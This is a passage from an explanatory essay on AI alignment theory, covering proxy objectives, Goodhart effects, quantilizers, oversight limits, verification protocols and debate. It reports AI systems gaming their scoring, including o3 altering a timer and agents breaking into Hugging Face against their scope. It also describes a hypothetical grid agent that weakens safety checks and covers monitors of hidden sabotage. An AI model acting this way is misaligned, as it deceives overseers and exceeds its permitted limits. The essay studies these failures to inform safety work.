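Barnett's argument weakens the inference that human values can't be specified because they are complex, since the overseer no longer has to write the complex part. It doesn't show that human values are simple. The description that developers query is spread across billions of weights, and the many people who wrote the training text supplied most of its content. Barnett concludes that the complexity of value is mostly a reason to have AI systems learn values, and that it provides little evidence about how difficult alignment is.

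A model's judgement can also be good enough for ordinary questions but too unreliable to serve as the objective of a powerful system, which may search for outcomes that the model wrongly rates as good. A model that can detect when it is being tested could answer every ethical question well but act differently from its answers.

### Compressing human preferences into principles

Developers often train language models on *preference data*, in which people choose the better of two answers to the same question. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a few written principles can reproduce those choices.

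Their method shows a language model each pair of answers with the person's choice and asks for principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group and checks how often each agrees with the data. The principles that agree most often form a short *constitution*. To test the constitution, the method has another model read it and judge pairs that weren't used to produce it.

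They first tested the method on data they had built from three known principles, such as preferring cats to dogs, with ten pairs for each principle. It often recovered principles close to the originals. They then used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. With 65 comparisons to learn from and 65 others for testing, GPT-4o did about as well with a constitution as when simply asked to choose the better answer.

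Because GPT-4o's answers already matched most of these choices, the researchers also reversed every label. GPT-4o's answers then matched 27 per cent of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66 per cent with one. With 324 comparisons for each part, the figures were 34 and 61 per cent. So a short text can convey preferences that go against a model's own tendencies, though random guessing would match 50 per cent of the labels.

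GPT-4o agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed labels, and therefore with 73 per cent of the original ones, so the request to choose the better answer conveyed a good deal by itself. If the researchers had reversed GPT-4o's answers, the answers would have matched 73 per cent of the reversed labels, compared with 66 per cent for the constitution, and the instruction to reverse them takes only one bit. But the method had to discover the reversal from examples, and its principles can also describe preferences that aren't simply the opposite of a model's own.

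The same words don't convey the same information to every model. With constitutions written by GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed labels. Anthropic's Claude models did better with one of these constitutions, though some of the benefit was lost. The number of principles an overseer needs therefore depends on what the model has already learned and how well it can follow instructions it would normally reject.

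Even 73 per cent agreement removes only about 16 per cent of the uncertainty in the labels, assuming both answers are equally likely to be the preferred one and mistakes are equally common in each direction. Young's ratio would be the same for 27 per cent agreement. Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from disagreement between the people who made the choices, which no shared list of principles could predict.

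*What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), by Rajiv Movva and colleagues, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. Across seven datasets, a few interpretable features accounted for most of what opaque models could predict about the choices. But the preferences differed between datasets. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while annotators in two other datasets disliked them. Users of the website LMArena tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content, so a short description can capture people's choices accurately and still be a bad objective.

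### Long specifications and their gaps

Developers now publish much longer documents about how their models should behave. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec had about 63 pages, and the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 has about 23,000 words. At roughly one bit per character, a common estimate for English text, the constitution contains about 140,000 bits. This is less than a millionth of the 160 billion bits in a model with ten billion 16-bit weights.

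Jifan Zhang and colleagues looked for gaps in such documents in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They generated many requests that force a choice between two legitimate values, such as a business's profit and fairness to its customers, and compared the answers of twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In more than 70,000 cases, the answers differed substantially in which values they favoured.

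Models from different companies may disagree because the companies want different behaviour, so disagreement doesn't by itself reveal a fault in any one specification. But when the researchers tested OpenAI's models against OpenAI's own specification, those models broke it much more often in cases where the twelve models disagreed. Some of these cases exposed contradictory principles, and others exposed wording that reasonable readers could interpret differently. The researchers deliberately chose difficult requests, so the results don't show how often such problems arise in ordinary use.

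Adding text to a specification can settle a particular conflict, for example by stating which of two principles takes priority. But each new clause can also introduce ambiguities, and no document will anticipate every request. When a specification doesn't cover a request, the model's training determines the answer, so two models can follow the same specification faithfully and still behave differently.

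## What happens when an approximate objective is optimised

No specification, written or learned, is likely to capture everything people want. An approximate one might be good enough, and Großmann accepts that many applications don't need perfect behaviour. But an objective that is right about nearly every case can still fail when a system searches for whatever scores best, because the search may find the cases where the objective is wrong.

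Suppose an AI system has to choose one of 1,000,000 plans using a *proxy objective*, a score that stands in for what people want. The score is exactly right for 999,900 plans. The other 100 are harmful but score higher than all the rest.

| How the system chooses | Chance of a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| At random | 1 in 10,000 |
| At random from the top 1 per cent (10,000 plans) | 1 in 100 |
| At random from the top 0.1 per cent (1,000 plans) | 1 in 10 |
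| The best-scoring plan | Certain |

An overseer who checked plans at random would need to check about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance of finding a harmful one. The overseer would find one immediately by checking the best-scoring plan, as long as they could recognise the harm.

If the 100 harmful plans were scattered through the ranking at random, the best-scoring plan would be harmful only one time in 10,000. But a plan can reach the top by being good or by having a score that is far too high, so searches tend to favour plans whose scores are overestimates. This is one form of *Goodhart's law*, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

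### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, 2021) study proxies that omit some of the things people value. In their model, more of each thing is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. They prove that if the system settles into a final state, everything the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If something omitted were still above its minimum, the system could raise its score by moving resources from it to something the proxy counts.

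Their example is a service that recommends content, whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four are 5. But the proxy keeps rising until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. The total is then about 14.1, worse than at the start.

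Their main theorem is that optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually push the true value below any given level. It assumes that a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that something the proxy omits can become bad enough to lower the true value that far. In the example, the damage is limited if none of the four numbers can fall below zero.

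The theorem doesn't cover proxies that include everything but get the weights wrong. In the same example, a proxy that includes all four numbers but gives well-being half its proper weight leads to a total of about 19.4, compared with 17.3 when well-being is left out. A rough measure of everything can therefore be better than exact measures of most things, although this depends on the shape of the trade-offs, and the designers still have to know what to include.

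### Low average error

Developers often train a model to predict people's judgements and then use its predictions as the objective. They usually check this *reward model* by measuring its average error on a set of examples. In 2024, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues proved that a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed average error, there are realistic distributions of data for which a reward model can have that error and still lead to high regret when a system optimises it.

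In the example of the million plans, if each plan is equally likely to appear in the data, an average error of 0.0001 points allows an error of one point on each of 100 plans, or of 100 points on a single plan. We can be sure that no plan's score is off by more than one point only if the average error is at most a millionth of a point.

A limit on the worst error is much more useful here. If every plan's score is within one point of its true value, the best-scoring plan is at most two points worse than the best plan. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a one-sided version of this guarantee. If the proxy never overestimates a plan by more than c points, the best-scoring plan is worth at least its score minus c, however badly the proxy underestimates other plans. As with the request filter, random tests can't establish such a limit.

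### Rare but enormous errors

Developers of language models often try to avoid over-optimisation by penalising changes from the original model. They usually measure the change with the *KL divergence*, which is how much evidence, in bits, an answer from the new model gives on average that it came from that model and not the original. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether the penalty works depends on how quickly errors in the reward become rarer as they get larger.

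A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance that an answer's reward is too high by more than t points is 1/t². One answer in 100 million from the original model is then overrated by more than 10,000 points. If the new model gives such answers one time in a thousand, its average reward rises by about 10 points or more, at a KL divergence of only about 0.015 bits. If it instead gives answers overrated by more than a million points one time in 100,000, its average reward rises by the same amount, at a KL divergence of about 0.0002 bits.

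When the errors have a heavy tail, even a very strict limit on KL divergence permits models that earn an enormous reward while being no better than the original. This proves that such models exist, but not that training will find them. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, raising the average error by 10 points would require a KL divergence of at least 72 bits.

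Kwa and colleagues also prove that the true value grows without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided that the errors and the true value are independent, both have thin tails, and the true value has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues show with a counterexample that independence matters. Suppose the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model is exactly right about answers whose quality is below −1 or above 1, but makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 on the rest. Nearly all the answers with extremely high scores are then mediocre answers that were scored with large errors. The paper gives the limit of their average quality as 0. The limit should be 1, because the better answers in the middle range need slightly smaller errors to get the same score, but quality stops improving in either case.

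Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, report that dependence between the goal and the errors doesn't change the nature of the effect when both have thin tails. The counterexample also has thin tails, so this can't mean that quality keeps rising under every form of dependence. When the errors have heavier tails than the goal, optimisation can make things worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that with some heavy-tailed errors, true value falls as scores rise near the top. If the errors are also most extreme for the worst outcomes, optimisation can do unlimited harm.

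Kwa and colleagues found that the rewards from two openly available reward models looked mostly thin-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for texts that one of the models would overrate. Producing the highest-scoring of these texts 1% of the time would add about 19 bits of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026. But there are more than 10^2000 possible texts, so a better search might have found one that the model overrated more.

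Earlier experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that optimising against small reward models did eventually reduce true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened because the models' errors depended on quality. Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to limit losses beyond the cap.

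### Systems that exploit their scores

Over-optimisation can happen without further training. In *best-of-n* sampling, a model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. In the example of the million plans, the best of 100 random plans is harmful about 1 per cent of the time, and the best of 10,000 about 63 per cent. Großmann cites 2025 work by Hadi Khalaf and colleagues, who found that this selection can likewise improve true quality at first and then reduce it.

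Agents that write code sometimes change the test instead of doing the task. In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs on a set of research-engineering tasks. In one case, it altered a timer to make its program appear to run fast. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, its answer was consistently no. The model could therefore identify the error in the objective that it had exploited.

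*ImpossibleBench*, by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, gives agents programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by breaking the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one version this way. The figure measures how readily the model cheats when it can't succeed honestly, so it is weak evidence of how often the model cheats in ordinary work.

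A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Großmann quotes a message in which one agent described the attack as "outside intended scope" but decided to continue because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

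### Catastrophe from a fixed objective

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. They imagine an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns rewards for preventing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent agent would be unlikely to manage either change.

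They prove that avoiding catastrophe can require an impractical amount of information about people's preferences. But their first theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, like the answers of a request filter chosen by coin tosses.

A second theorem lets the system generalise perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes are about equally hard to reach. But the bound depends on the cluster that is easiest to reach. If one cluster contained every outcome in which the grid runs normally, a capable system could nearly always reach it, and the bound would require no more than roughly the information needed to identify one safe cluster.

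They also show that even a proxy containing a tiny fraction of a bit of information can do some good if optimisation is weak enough. This holds when some policies that look equally good in advance are in fact better than others. Designers can't tell from the theorem how weak the optimisation has to be.

### Optimising less

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizers* are one way to weaken optimisation. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her guarantee that choosing from the top 1 per cent has at most 100 times the expected harm of choosing from the whole distribution. The limit holds because this quantilizer picks no action more than 100 times as often as the trusted distribution does. In the example of the million plans, the risk rises by exactly 100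 times, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

A quantilizer gives up most of the benefit of finding an exceptional plan. If 50 of the top 10,000 plans would cure a disease, it has a 0.5 per cent chance of choosing one. Narrowing the selection improves the scores but raises the risk, and if it chooses from only the top 0.01 per cent, every choice is harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that designers have no obvious way to choose the cutoff or find a distribution they can trust. The risk also accumulates, so a hundred independent choices, each with a 1 per cent risk, have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one harmful plan. Competition may push developers to select more narrowly.

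A quantilizer's design also doesn't specifically favour building successors that are quantilizers. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer might avoid handing its decisions to a system that simply maximises the score, if doing so is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. Safety again depends on that distribution.

Carey proves that the guarantee requires a limit on how far the proxy can underestimate an action. Without that limit, the trusted distribution might look safe on average only because rare, enormous benefits balance its harms, and a quantilizer could keep the harms but lose the benefits. In that case, only imitating the whole distribution has a guarantee.

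Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise this reward leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than full optimisation on all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation only on the hopping task, when they copied the top 1 per cent of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

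### Uncertainty and repeated correction

A system could also use several possible objectives and avoid plans that score badly on any of them. Suppose two proxies each overrate 100 of the same million harmful plans, and their errors are independent. On average, both would overrate only 0.01 plans, so requiring a high score from both would almost always exclude every harmful plan. But reward models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining reward models reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, partly for this reason. A cautious system may also reject good plans or keep asking people for guidance.

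People can instead correct the objective as they see its effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can reach the best possible outcome if the system leaves unchanged everything the current objective doesn't mention. At each stage, people tell the system to trade off the thing they currently most want to increase against the thing they least want to increase.

In the recommendation example, they might first set an objective that includes only revenue and diversity, which would move from 1 and 7 to 5 each. They could then do the same with a second objective for engagement and well-being. The total would reach 20, the best possible, even though each objective includes only two of the four numbers.

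It is hard to make a system leave many things unchanged when nobody has told it about them. Without that restriction, and if we assume nothing else about its behaviour, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch the system off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can still guarantee some improvement if people know what matters most at each stage and the system doesn't waste resources, doesn't interfere with corrections, and changes the world slowly compared with how often people correct it. A system that could raise the total from 16 to its peak and then lower it to 14.1 between two reviews would be too fast.

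### Prohibitions

A prohibition can be much simpler than a full account of what people value. If all 100 harmful plans involve switching off a safety sensor, a one-line rule against doing so excludes them all, and the highest-scoring plan that remains is also the best. If the harmful plans have nothing in common, a list of them is still short, but someone has to find them before they can be listed.

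A system that obeys the rule may still look for a way around it, for example by leaving the sensor on but changing the threshold that triggers it. Marklund and colleagues note that designers can usually fix a failure once they know about it, but can't list every failure in advance.

Designers can make a prohibition more robust by making it too broad. A rule against touching any safety equipment would also prevent useful maintenance, but a search can't exploit that mistake to do harm, as long as inaction is safe. Such a rule does exclude good plans, and may exclude most of them if the designers know little about where the danger lies.

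## Whether an overseer must be as complex as the system it checks

Designers who can't list every danger in advance may want an overseer to watch the AI system as it runs and step in when something goes wrong. Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, offers an old reason to think that no overseer can control a system that can do more things than the overseer can respond to.

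### The law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, made this argument exact in the 1950s. A disturbance D threatens some outcome E, and a regulator tries to keep E steady by choosing a response R to each disturbance. The *variety* of D, R or E is the logarithm of the number of values it can take, or its entropy if some values are more likely than others. Suppose that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The *law of requisite variety* then states that

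H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

*The Law of Requisite Variety* explains that when a regulator responds to two disturbances in the same way, the outcomes differ. Only a larger set of responses can reduce the number of outcomes.

For example, suppose that between 0 and 7 litres of rain fall into a tank each day, with each whole number equally likely, and an operator can drain 0, 1, 2 or 3 litres. The rain has three bits of variety and the operator's responses have at most two, so the daily change in the tank's volume must have at least one. The operator can reach this minimum by draining all the rain if at most 3 litres fall, and 4 litres less than the rainfall otherwise. The tank then gains either 0 or 4 litres each day.

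But if the tank overflows only when the water rises by more than 4 litres in a day, and the operator only wants to prevent that, draining 3 litres every day is enough. This takes no variety at all. The law allows for such cases with a term K, for variety that disappears without any change in the regulator's response:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

When the operator always drains 3 litres, all eight amounts of rain lead to the same outcome, no overflow. K is therefore three bits, so the law requires nothing of the operator.

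The same applies to a guard that stands in front of the request filter and either passes a request on or refuses it. If all that matters is whether a forbidden request gets through, refusing gives the same harmless outcome for all 1,048,576 requests, so K is 20 bits. The requests have 20 bits of variety and the guard's responses have one, so the lower limit on V(E) is 20 − 1 − 20 = −1, which rules out nothing. If K were zero, the limit would be 19 bits. A guard that reads three bits enforces the rule, whether the system behind it is a one-line program or a language model.

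Variety is also different from program length. A program that repeats whatever it receives has as many responses as inputs, but fits on one line. So even when the law requires a million different responses, the overseer can be simple.

The law matters more to an overseer who has to choose the right response to each action quickly. Choosing among 1,000 possible responses 100 times a second requires processing about 1,000 bits a second. A person who reads 250 words a minute takes in roughly 25 bits a second, at one bit per character. People therefore can't steer a system this fast if every action needs its own correction, although they may be able to block whole classes of action in advance.

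### What the good regulator theorem proves

A related slogan, that a regulator must contain a model of what it regulates, comes from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). If an overseer of an AI system needed a model of the whole system, it would presumably have to be about as complex as the system.

In their setup, the system's state and the regulator's action together determine an outcome, and a regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action when the system is in the same state.

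To prove this, suppose a regulator's actions in some state sometimes lead to outcome A and sometimes to outcome B. This regulator isn't optimal, because it could make the outcomes more predictable by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. All the actions an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can always use the same action in that state without changing the outcome.

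This is much weaker than the slogan. The function can be constant, so an operator who drains 3 litres every day counts as a "model" of the rain. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that copies the system's state also counts, and that the proof assumes the regulator knows this state perfectly. Conant and Ashby note that other optimal regulators need not be models, though they call these unnecessarily complex.

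Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a replacement that covers every good regulator in their sense. They specify a set of acceptable states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C, and call an agent a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, it and its environment stay within that set forever. An observer can then always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment that change consistently with what it senses. But these beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation and can be trivial. For example, an observer can interpret a guard that refuses every request as believing only that the next request could be anything.

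Wentworth also gives conditions under which a regulator does need a model. The regulator receives information in two stages, and must store as little as possible from the first while still making the best possible decision after the second. If the problems it could face in the second stage are varied enough, it has to store exactly what the first stage showed about the probability of each state of the system.

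If an inspector reads a filter's table today and must answer a question about any possible request tomorrow, the inspector has to remember the whole table, which may take 1,048,576 bits. One bit is enough if the inspector already knows the question will be whether the filter refuses every request that begins with 111. An overseer therefore needs a full model of the system only if nobody can say in advance what it will have to decide.

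### Side effects that nobody can correct

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, argues that control of advanced AI would fail for physical reasons. The argument concerns machinery that learns, maintains itself and produces its own parts without people. A control system would have to detect the machinery's effects, model them, predict how they will spread, compare them with what people need and correct them. Ellen says the signals used for control would be a tiny fraction of all the physical signals involved, so most side effects would escape correction.

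Some of these side effects would also help the machinery's parts survive and multiply. Ellen expects such effects to accumulate through a kind of natural selection, whatever goals the designers gave the machinery. Hardware tolerates a wider range of temperatures and pressures than human bodies do, so the environment would gradually change to suit the machines and become lethal to people. Ellen outlines this argument without giving the formal reasoning.

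The number of uncontrolled signals reveals little about whether control is adequate. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature without controlling the individual movements of some 10^27 air molecules, because those movements mostly cancel out. Ellen accepts that all control is incomplete and that what matters is whether the available control is enough.

The argument therefore depends on selection. Selection requires parts that vary and pass on their variations, and manufacturers can limit such variation by copying digital designs with error correction. An overseer could also monitor the few quantities that people's lives depend on, such as temperature and oxygen, without tracing every cause. Whether selection would still overcome these measures depends on how fast variations spread and how fast somebody corrects them. Ellen gives no figures for either.

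However, an overseer that monitors only outcomes can respond only after something has gone wrong. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that respond to errors from those that respond to causes. For example, a centre in a cow's brain produces more heat when the blood gets colder, but the blood has to cool first. Nerves in the skin detect cold air and let the cow react before its blood cools. A regulator that relies only on errors can never remove all the variation in the outcome, so if a single failure would be catastrophic, the overseer needs some warning of its causes.

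### A tower of supervisors

If no simple program can check a general AI system, a second AI system might check it, with a third to check the second. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this never ends, because each added supervisor raises the same problem one level up. In his *supervisory tower*, M₀ is the system people want to control, and each M₍ₙ₊₁₎ verifies that Mₙ is safe. He proves that if every supervisor can run any program and rewrite itself, no algorithm can determine in general whether a supervisor will still supervise correctly after its next change.

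He concludes that proposals for *scalable oversight*, in which people or weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones, face a dilemma. A supervisor weaker than the system has blind spots the system can exploit, and one as strong as the system is just as hard to certify.

His argument doesn't justify all of the theorem's assumptions. He says that a supervisor must be able to run any program because otherwise it couldn't represent everything the supervised system might do. Even if that is right, it gives no reason for the supervisor to rewrite itself. If its code never changes, its next version is identical to the current one, so it is certain to remain as correct as it is now. People still have to establish that the original code is correct, but they only have to do this once.

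A supervisor that checks proofs doesn't have to represent everything the system might do. It only has to confirm that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones, and a fixed program that always halts can do this.

### Proofs that travel with the program

In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee proposed *proof-carrying code*. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program meets a safety policy, such as never reading another program's memory. The recipient runs a small checker on both before using the program. The recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier or know how the proof was found, and if somebody tampers with the program so that the proof no longer applies, the check fails. Hasan's proposal to attach a proof to each output of an AI system follows the same pattern.

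Proof checkers can be far smaller than the proofs they check. The core of HOL Light, a program for checking mathematics, has about 400 lines of code. In 2014 a team led by Thomas Hales used it and another proof assistant to complete a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres. Referees had been unable to check all of Hales's original 1998 proof. A computer-generated proof from 2016, about colouring whole numbers that form Pythagorean triples, takes up about 200 terabytes.

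Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the verifier stays fast and tractable under proof-carrying code. But the system can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long, and it has to stop after each change to itself until the new version passes the check. Sound but incomplete verifiers usually impose such restrictions. They could be severe here, since nobody knows how to prove much about what language models will do. But the difficulty is in finding proofs, and a more complex checker wouldn't make them easier to find.

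### Counting violations with the sum-check protocol

An ordinary proof checker has to read the whole proof. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier instead questions a powerful but untrusted *prover*, using random numbers that the prover can't predict. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised one such method, the *sum-check protocol*, around 1990. It lets a verifier check a sum with a huge number of terms by evaluating the formula for those terms at a single random point, usually not one of the inputs in the sum.

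Suppose the request filter is a complicated circuit of logic gates, and the prover claims that it allows no request that begins with 111. Checking this directly takes 131,072 runs. To use the protocol, the two sides first turn the gates into arithmetic, replacing "a AND b" with a × b and "NOT a" with 1 − a. The result is a polynomial g(x₁, ..., x₂₀) that equals 1 if the request is a violation and 0 if it isn't. The number of violations is the sum of g over all 1,048,576 requests.

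The first bit of a request can only be 0 or 1, but the polynomial also has a value when x₁ is another number, such as 57. The protocol relies on these extra values. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime p, and no variable in g has an exponent above d.

In the first round, the prover sums g over all values of the other 19 bits but leaves x₁ as an unknown. This gives a polynomial s(X), which takes at most d + 1 numbers to send. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) equals the claimed number of violations, then picks a random number r₁ below p and asks the prover to justify the value s(r₁). That value is a sum over 19 bits, so they can repeat the procedure for each remaining bit. After 20 rounds, the verifier computes g(r₁, ..., r₂₀) itself and compares it with the prover's last claim.

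A smaller filter shows why lying usually fails. Suppose requests have two bits and the filter should refuse 11 but allows everything. Then g = x₁x₂ and there is one violation, but the prover claims there are none. With p = 101, the correct polynomial is s(X) = X, which gives s(0) + s(1) = 1 and would expose the lie. The prover might instead send 1 − 2X, which gives 1 + (−1) = 0 and passes the check. The two polynomials agree modulo 101 only at X = 34, so for the other 100 possible values of r₁, the prover must defend another false claim in the next round.

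An honest prover always passes. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d values, so a lying prover escapes detection in any one round with probability at most d/p. Over all 20 rounds, the probability is at most 20d/p, which is less than one in 100 trillion if d is 1,000 and p is about 2.3 × 10^18.

The prover may have to compute g a million times, but the verifier computes it once and reads about 20,000 numbers. Adi Shamir showed in 1990 that a verifier limited to polynomial time can check any claim in PSPACE this way, with a tiny chance of error. A verifier can therefore be far weaker than the prover, which may do most of the work even if Gumbau Mezquita is right that checking an AI system can be PSPACE-hard.

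The verifier still has to read the circuit to compute g at the end. For a model with ten billion 16-bit weights, that means reading 20 gigabytes. The degree d can also double with each layer of gates, so protocols for deep circuits check one layer at a time.

With cryptographic methods, an overseer doesn't have to read the weights again if the developer publishes a short fingerprint of them in advance. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported proofs for language models with 13 billion weights. Each proof took less than 15 minutes to produce and was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Such a proof shows that an answer came from a particular model, which is useful if a developer might secretly substitute another one, but it doesn't show that the answer is safe.

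Sum-check doesn't work for a goal written in ordinary language, because its final step needs a value for an impossible input, such as a request whose first bit is 57. A person can judge whether a reply to a real request contains dangerous advice, but not a reply to a request like that. Developers could replace the person with a trained classifier, which has a formula that can be evaluated on such inputs. The protocol would then count the replies that the classifier labels dangerous, but the classifier is a proxy for the goal and may be wrong.

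### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. This method, called debate, can use a person's judgement directly, because the judge only answers ordinary questions. They hoped it would be harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one. In an idealised version with perfect debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs cover. But perfect debaters might need exponential computing time.

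*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, reduced the work the honest debater has to do. Suppose an argument has a million steps, and a person could check any one of them. The honest debater writes out all the steps, the opponent picks one it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs roughly as much computation as working through the argument takes, even if the opponent can use exponentially more.

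Human judgements also vary, so the protocol assumes that small changes in how likely people are to give each answer have only a limited effect on the conclusion. The number of judgements needed then depends on the size of this effect, not on the length of the argument.

A more restrictive assumption is that the honest debater can write out a complete argument in steps that people can check. A dishonest debater can exploit this by presenting a long argument that contains an error, even without knowing where the error is. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to find the faulty step. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020 after experiments with human debaters.

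*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses obfuscation with a debate between two AI systems, a prover and an estimator. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives a probability that each one is true. The prover must then choose one smaller claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

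Suppose a dishonest prover presents 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each step a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that at least one is false is about 63 per cent, so the estimator can doubt the conclusion without finding the error. To win, the prover would have to show that a particular estimate is wrong, but it doesn't know which one to challenge.

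An honest argument that needs 1,000 such steps would look just as doubtful. The guarantee therefore requires the argument to be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the steps' probabilities don't change the conclusion much. An argument with several independent lines of evidence may be stable, but a long mathematical proof in which every step is essential may not be. Nobody knows how many safety-relevant questions have stable arguments.

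A debate protocol also guarantees nothing about systems that play it badly. Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute set out what else developers would need in *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (2025). Training would have to produce systems that are good at the debate game, and those systems would have to stay honest after deployment. Developers would also have to deploy them only where some mistakes are tolerable, because debate during training doesn't rule out every error.

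### How well weaker overseers do

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debates about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. These judges lacked information more than ability, so the experiment provides little evidence about debaters whose reasoning a judge can't follow.

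In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people with strong prior beliefs to judge factual claims about COVID-19 after hearing either two AI advisers on opposite sides or a single adviser. Debate improved accuracy by about 10 per cent overall, with a gain of about 15 per cent for people with mainstream beliefs and only about 5 per cent for sceptics. This suggests that the value of debate depends on the judge as well as the debaters.

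Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues measured something close to Gumbau Mezquita's tower in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They gave AI models Elo ratings, like those of chess players, and estimated how an overseer's chance of success changes as the system it oversees gets stronger. They then calculated what would happen if each trusted model checked a somewhat stronger one, which became the next overseer. With the best number of levels and a total gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates were:

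| Task | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7 per cent |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5 per cent |
| Finding back doors in code | 10.0 per cent |
| War game | 9.4 per cent |

In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage is expected to score about 91 per cent. Success rates fell further for larger gaps. A tower of overseers can therefore be unreliable even when no undecidability theorem applies, because the chances of failure add up across levels. The large differences between tasks also suggest that designers can gain a lot by choosing a task that favours the overseer.

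Organising a weak overseer's work better can also help it. In *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (2025), Neil Kale and colleagues tested AI monitors that read records of an agent's actions and looked for hidden sabotage. Weaker models could reliably monitor stronger agents when a program divided the records into parts and combined the monitor's findings from each. Sending only the suspicious cases to people increased the share of sabotage caught by about 15 per cent, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. But the agents weren't selected for having learned to evade this particular kind of monitor.

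### Learning to check without ever approving a mistake

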